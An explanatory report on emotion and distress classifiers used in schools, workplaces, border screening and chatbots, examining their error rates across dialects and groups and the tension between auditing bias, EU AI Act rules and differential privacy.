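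The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. The district argues that it needs such software to comply with laws including the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). When student journalists asked for documents about the switch, the district delayed for months, and a federal judge ruled that it had not acted in good faith. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. The ruling covered only the records dispute, and a jury trial on the main claims is due to begin in January 2027.

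Gaggle doesn't seem to have published error rates by race, dialect or first language, so it's unclear whose writing its software gets wrong most often. Emotion classifiers tend to label too much African American Vernacular English as angry, so a system that screens for threats might also flag Black students' jokes more often than other students'.

### Workplace chat

In February 2024, CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, a company whose software analyses messages on apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Delta told CNBC it monitored trends and sentiment to gather feedback, while AstraZeneca said it used Aware for legal searches but not to track sentiment or toxicity.

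Aware's chief executive said that the sentiment tool couldn't identify individual employees. A separate tool could, if it found a threat or another risk that the employer had defined in advance. This is much milder than the arrangement at Lena's company, where her manager sees her anger score. A chart showing that thousands of staff dislike a new policy could benefit them somewhat if managers act on it. The same chart for a small team would give its members much less anonymity.

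Employees have little chance to dispute a trend line, and those who don't know that their employer measures sentiment can't object at all. Aware doesn't seem to have published error rates by dialect or language. Those rates matter even when the results are anonymous, because a warehouse where many people write in African American Vernacular English could look angrier than headquarters. Aware's customers may have changed their practices since 2024.

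### Emotion labels at the US border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has spent millions of dollars on software from Fivecast, a company that offers to detect "sentiment and emotion" in online posts. The technology news site 404 Media discovered this from internal documents it obtained through freedom of information requests. Fivecast's product, ONYX, collects material from large and small social media platforms and charts emotions such as anger and disgust. Officials can use it to examine a person, group, event or single post. 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* reports that it can also follow someone's emotions over time.

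CBP told 404 Media that it analyses publicly available information about travellers who it believes may threaten public safety, national security, or lawful trade and travel. If so, officials already suspect a person before they look at their posts, which could make a misleading label more dangerous. An officer who expects hostility and sees a chart of rising anger may take an ambiguous joke as confirmation.

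Another CBP tool, Babel X, can link travellers' posts to their Social Security numbers and locations. Vice's *Homeland Security Uses AI Tool to Analyze Social Media* reported that the agency was using it to screen travellers, including US citizens and refugees. Officials can therefore link whatever they infer from a post to a named person.

In its *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025, CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, lists a CBP tool for analysing social media as "high-impact" and already in use. It isn't clear whether this tool is ONYX. An officer checks what the tool finds, and the department says that the output is not the sole basis for any action or decision. That rules out refusing someone entry because of a score alone, but a score could still determine whose posts an officer reads.

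CBP and Fivecast don't seem to have published any error rates for the emotion labels, overall or by group. Travellers write in hundreds of languages, and classifiers have done far worse in some, such as Yoruba and Emakhuwa, than in English. No emotion label is publicly known to have exposed a real threat or led officials to stop an innocent person. Travellers who were stopped would be unlikely to learn that a label had played a part, so they could hardly challenge it.

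### Distress in chatbots

A chatbot maker can respond to a flagged conversation without telling anyone else. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which it said applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A false alarm then leads to little more than a slower or more cautious answer. OpenAI also planned to let people add a trusted contact, which would give them some say in who hears about a crisis.

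The following month, OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of three kinds of difficulty. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* gives the percentages, and the numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
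| possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

These are estimates of what appears in conversations, not diagnoses. Because the condition is rare, small errors can change the estimates a lot. They also leave out people in danger who never mention it.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. Experts who compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's found a smaller reduction in undesirable replies, of 39–52%. Either reduction would considerably benefit users in trouble, but both figures measure how well the model replied, not what share of distressed users it recognised.

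OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that harmful content sometimes got past the company's safeguards because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks of self-harm and violence that become clear only over several messages. In its internal tests, this left everyday conversations largely unchanged, and users showed no meaningful preference between the versions. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published error rates by language, dialect or age for any of this detection.

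Since July 2026, Meta has gone further by alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A dedicated AI system finds the conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. The service started in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. In October, Meta also began alerting parents to repeated searches for self-harm content on Facebook, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*.

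Meta says it will alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and it accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. That is reasonable if the parent responds kindly. But if the teenager turned to a chatbot because of problems at home, even a correct alert could make matters worse, as it reportedly did for the student in Durham. Meta hasn't said how often its alerts are wrong, or whether the error rate differs between groups of teenagers.

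Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that a teenager or adult is about to take their own life. This could save people who have told nobody else. But a misread message could also send police to someone's home, whereas the same mistake in ChatGPT's routing system would only have changed which model replied.

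## Where reducing bias and protecting privacy conflict

Gaggle, Aware, Meta and OpenAI don't seem to have published error rates by dialect or race. To calculate these rates, a company has to know who wrote each text, and many writers have good reason not to say. Reducing the errors often takes more information still, because the classifier has to be trained on more writing from the people it misreads. For example, a collection of posts by transgender teenagers, labelled for distress, could help a school's software detect their distress more accurately, but a leak could expose which of them were in distress.

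### Finding out who wrote each text

Suppose a classifier wrongly marks 10% of one group's calm posts as angry and 20% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an auditor needs about 200 calm posts from each group, each by a different writer. If the rates are 10% and 12%, the auditor needs about 3,800 from each. If the smaller group makes up 1% of a platform's million users, the auditor needs posts from more than a third of its members.

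A company that doesn't want to ask people for their demographic details can guess them from names, neighbourhoods or writing style. But each guess creates a new piece of sensitive information. Ana, who told her friends she was awake at 4 a.m., could end up with "probably Hispanic" stored next to her sadness score.

Wrong guesses also distort the audit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 writers belong to the group with the 20% error rate, and the other 900 have the 10% rate. A program correctly identifies 80 of the 100, but also puts 90 of the others in the group. The audit will show a false positive rate of 14.7% for the 170 people assigned to the group and 10.2% for everyone else, a gap of 4.5 percentage points instead of 10. An audit could also exaggerate the gap, because a program that guesses from dialect will mostly pick out people who use the dialect heavily, and the classifier may misread them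 more often than other members of their group.

Asking people is more accurate and respectful, but Mohammad also asks whether they can delete their answers later and describe themselves in their own words. Even when a form allows free descriptions, researchers often ignore them or merge them into broader categories.

Swapping names in invented sentences needs no personal data, but it doesn't give error rates for real people.

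The TalkLife study shows how protecting privacy can leave a bias unmeasured. Smirnov and colleagues didn't have to guess anyone's gender, but they kept the posts away from outside services and so couldn't test the larger commercial models. That decision seems right, since people had written the posts for other TalkLife users, not for an AI company. The disadvantage falls on men whose messages the larger models now score without that test.

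### The EU's rule on using sensitive data to correct bias

A company in the EU can ask about gender and age under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Race, like health, is a special category of data, so a company needs an exception to process it. The company probably also needs an exception to process a guess that someone is Black, even if the guess is wrong.

The AI Act provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Originally, only the makers of high-risk systems could use it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that rule with a new Article 4a. This also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the makers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and all these conditions apply:

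- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work
- the company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access
- no other party receives or sees the data
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
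- the company records why it needed the data

For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

Companies have been able to use Article 4a since July 2026 because it is in a part of the Act that already applies. The duty to look for bias covers fewer systems and starts with the high-risk rules in December 2027. It will apply to makers of the kind of software that scores Lena's messages. A social network whose distress classifier isn't high-risk may test it for bias under Article 4a, but the article doesn't require this.

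The exception rests on a substantial public interest, not on consent, so a company might use it without asking the people concerned. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepted that using sensitive data puts the people it describes at risk, but noted that undetected bias may harm many more people once a system is in use. They therefore supported the wider exception in principle, but objected that the proposal had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The final text restored the stricter wording.

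Civil society groups were more critical. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with groups including Amnesty International, warns that the exception could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also argues that pseudonymisation is weak protection, because advanced AI tools can re-identify people. Posts are particularly vulnerable, since a distinctive story can identify its writer without a name. EDRi adds that regulators will find it hard to check how companies use the data in systems that aren't high-risk, because most of the Act's requirements don't apply to those systems.

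The rules may change again. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU countries agreed their position on a separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, on 21 October 2026. The proposal would make it easier to train AI on personal data, but it isn't law yet.

### Learning someone's usual tone

A classifier can make fewer mistakes about people if it accounts for how they normally write. Mohammad describes a person's usual emotional state, how often they leave it and how quickly they return. Someone who always writes bluntly may not be angry when they write "Fine.", but the same word from someone who is usually chatty could be a sign of anger.

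Suppose Lena's messages get an average anger score of 0.60 and a colleague's get 0.20, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each then writes a message that scores 0.70. A system that flags everything above 0.50 would flag both messages, along with most of Lena's others. But Lena's message is one standard deviation above her own average and her colleague's is five above theirs, so only the colleague's is unusual for its writer.

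Subtracting each person's average score from their new scores could reduce dialect bias without anyone recording race. If a classifier overestimates anger by roughly the same amount in everything a person writes in African American Vernacular English, the subtraction removes the error. It won't help if the classifier misreads only some of their expressions. It could also hide real distress, because someone who has been miserable for a year will look normal compared with their own average.

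Learning a person's usual pattern requires a longer record of that person. Estimating Lena's average to within about 0.02 takes around 25 messages. The software could delete the messages and keep only the average and standard deviation, but her employer could still use these to tell what mood she is usually in and when it changes. Mohammad calls context a "double-edged sword" for this reason. Systems that use a person's usual pattern are more likely to work for diverse groups, but Mohammad says they need meaningful consent. Employees can't easily give that consent to an employer.

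### The unequal cost of differential privacy

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, which somebody may later extract. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Suppose that two sets of training data, x and y, differ in only one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes S:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

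δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a lower ε means stronger privacy. Ignoring δ, an ε of 2 means that including someone's record can make an outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. With an ε of 9, the limit is about 8,100 times, which is a very weak guarantee. Real attacks usually achieve much less than this worst case. If each record is a single post, people who contributed hundreds of posts have less protection.

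Differential privacy protects the people whose writing was used to train the model, but it doesn't protect Ana if the company uses the finished model to score her post and sells the result.

In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the change to the model's weights that would most quickly reduce its error on that example. Private training adds two steps:

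1. **Clipping.** If a gradient is longer than a set limit, the software shrinks it to that limit, so no single example can change the model too much.
2. **Noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and uses the result to update the model.

Clipping and adding noise can both affect small groups more than large ones. Suppose the clipping limit is 1, and a batch contains 252 tweets in a common dialect and 4 in a rare one. The model handles the common dialect fairly well, so each of those tweets has a gradient of length 2, which clipping halves. It handles the rare dialect badly, so each of those gradients has a length of 20, and clipping removes 95% of it. After clipping, the gradients from the common dialect can add up to a length of 252, but those from the rare dialect can add up to only 4. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 hardly affects what the model learns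 from the common dialect, but can easily disrupt what the model learns from the rare one.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used images of handwritten digits to show that differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for rare classes than for common ones. They cut the number of 8s in the training data to 500, against about 6,000 for each other digit. A model trained without differential privacy recognised 97% of the 8s. With either gradient clipping or added noise alone, the figure was 93%, but with both, as in differentially private training, it fell to 77%. Accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%.

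They also trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. Private training hardly affected accuracy on the standard tweets, but reduced it much more on the African American English ones. The experiment is weaker evidence about dialect than it seems. The labels came from emojis and other symbols in the tweets, not from people. Private training was also so slow that the researchers made the task easier by adding a special emoji, chosen by sentiment and dialect, to 90% of the tweets. The models could therefore find the answer without understanding the dialect, so the result mainly shows that private training is bad at learning rare clues.

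Later research has found a less consistent pattern. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which private training had unequal effects even when groups were almost the same size, and one in which a larger group lost more because its data was more complex. Another study found unequal effects on two text datasets. Stronger privacy sometimes narrows the gap between groups, but only because the model becomes more random for everyone.

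One team suggested in 2023 that the problem would mostly disappear if developers chose training settings, such as the learning rate, specifically for private models. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets of tables and images. Choosing settings this way often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness, but didn't reliably remove the gap. Trying many settings also leaks some private information.

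*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) tested VaultGemma-1B, a small language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model was less likely than two similar models to prefer stereotyped sentences, but this improvement didn't carry over reliably to writing text, answering questions or making predictions about people. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found that private training of image generators can harm underrepresented groups more than others, but doesn't always. Neither study tested emotion recognition, so developers who use private training should measure its effect on each group themselves.

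### Possible ways out

Paying people to contribute their writing, with their consent, avoids guessing their demographics or collecting their data secretly. But the people who agree may not be typical of their group, and payment puts more pressure on people who need the money. Consent can also be hard to withdraw, because deleting someone's writing from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from models already trained on it.

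Training a classifier to understand a dialect also makes it more useful for monitoring everyone who writes in that dialect, and the people who contribute posts can't consent for the rest. A community organisation could hold the data and license it for some purposes, such as crisis lines, but not for others, such as policing. This would give the group some of the control that individual consent can't. It works only if the organisation represents the community and can enforce its terms, and enforcement is very difficult once somebody has published a model. Training on community material also doesn't guarantee a fairer model. Latimer, which was trained partly on oral histories, had disparities close to those of GPT-4o-mini.

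For audits, a secure setting is probably the best option. The posts and people's descriptions of themselves stay on a protected computer, the auditor runs the classifier there, and only the error rates leave. This could have let Smirnov and colleagues test larger models, if the companies had agreed to install copies there. In the EU, it is unclear whether an outside auditor would count as an "other party" under Article 4a. Auditors may also have to collect a new sample for each later test, because of the duty to delete the data.

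Error rates can reveal something about individuals when a group is very small. Auditors can prevent this by adding noise to the counts behind the rates, but this distorts the rates for small groups most. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would typically change a rate based on 50 posts by about 3 percentage points, and one based on 5,000 posts by only 0.03 points.

Software that runs on the user's own device suits tools that advise only the writer. Lena's laptop could learn her usual tone and warn her that a message sounds angry, without telling her employer. But the developer can't see which groups get bad advice unless some users volunteer for an audit. Developers can also train a shared model on people's devices and collect only the changes to its weights. Those changes can reveal private information, so developers may clip them and add noise. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov simulated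 this with posts by 80,000 Reddit users, the private model predicted the next word about as well overall as an ordinary one, but did worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. Running the software locally doesn't protect the writer's privacy if the device then sends a "distress" label to a school or insurer.

A company can avoid both problems by not building the system. An insurer that doesn't use a sadness score for Ana has no reason to collect her ethnicity to make the score fairer. Difficulty getting demographic data doesn't excuse a company from doing the audit. If it can't find out how often its classifier misreads a group without violating the members' privacy, it shouldn't use the classifier to make decisions about them.

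A crisis line with a backlog of messages has a stronger case for building emotion recognition software. It could ask people after a conversation, when they are no longer in crisis, whether they would help test the software. Until it knows the error rates for different groups, it could use the scores to answer some messages sooner, but still have a counsellor read every message within a fixed time.
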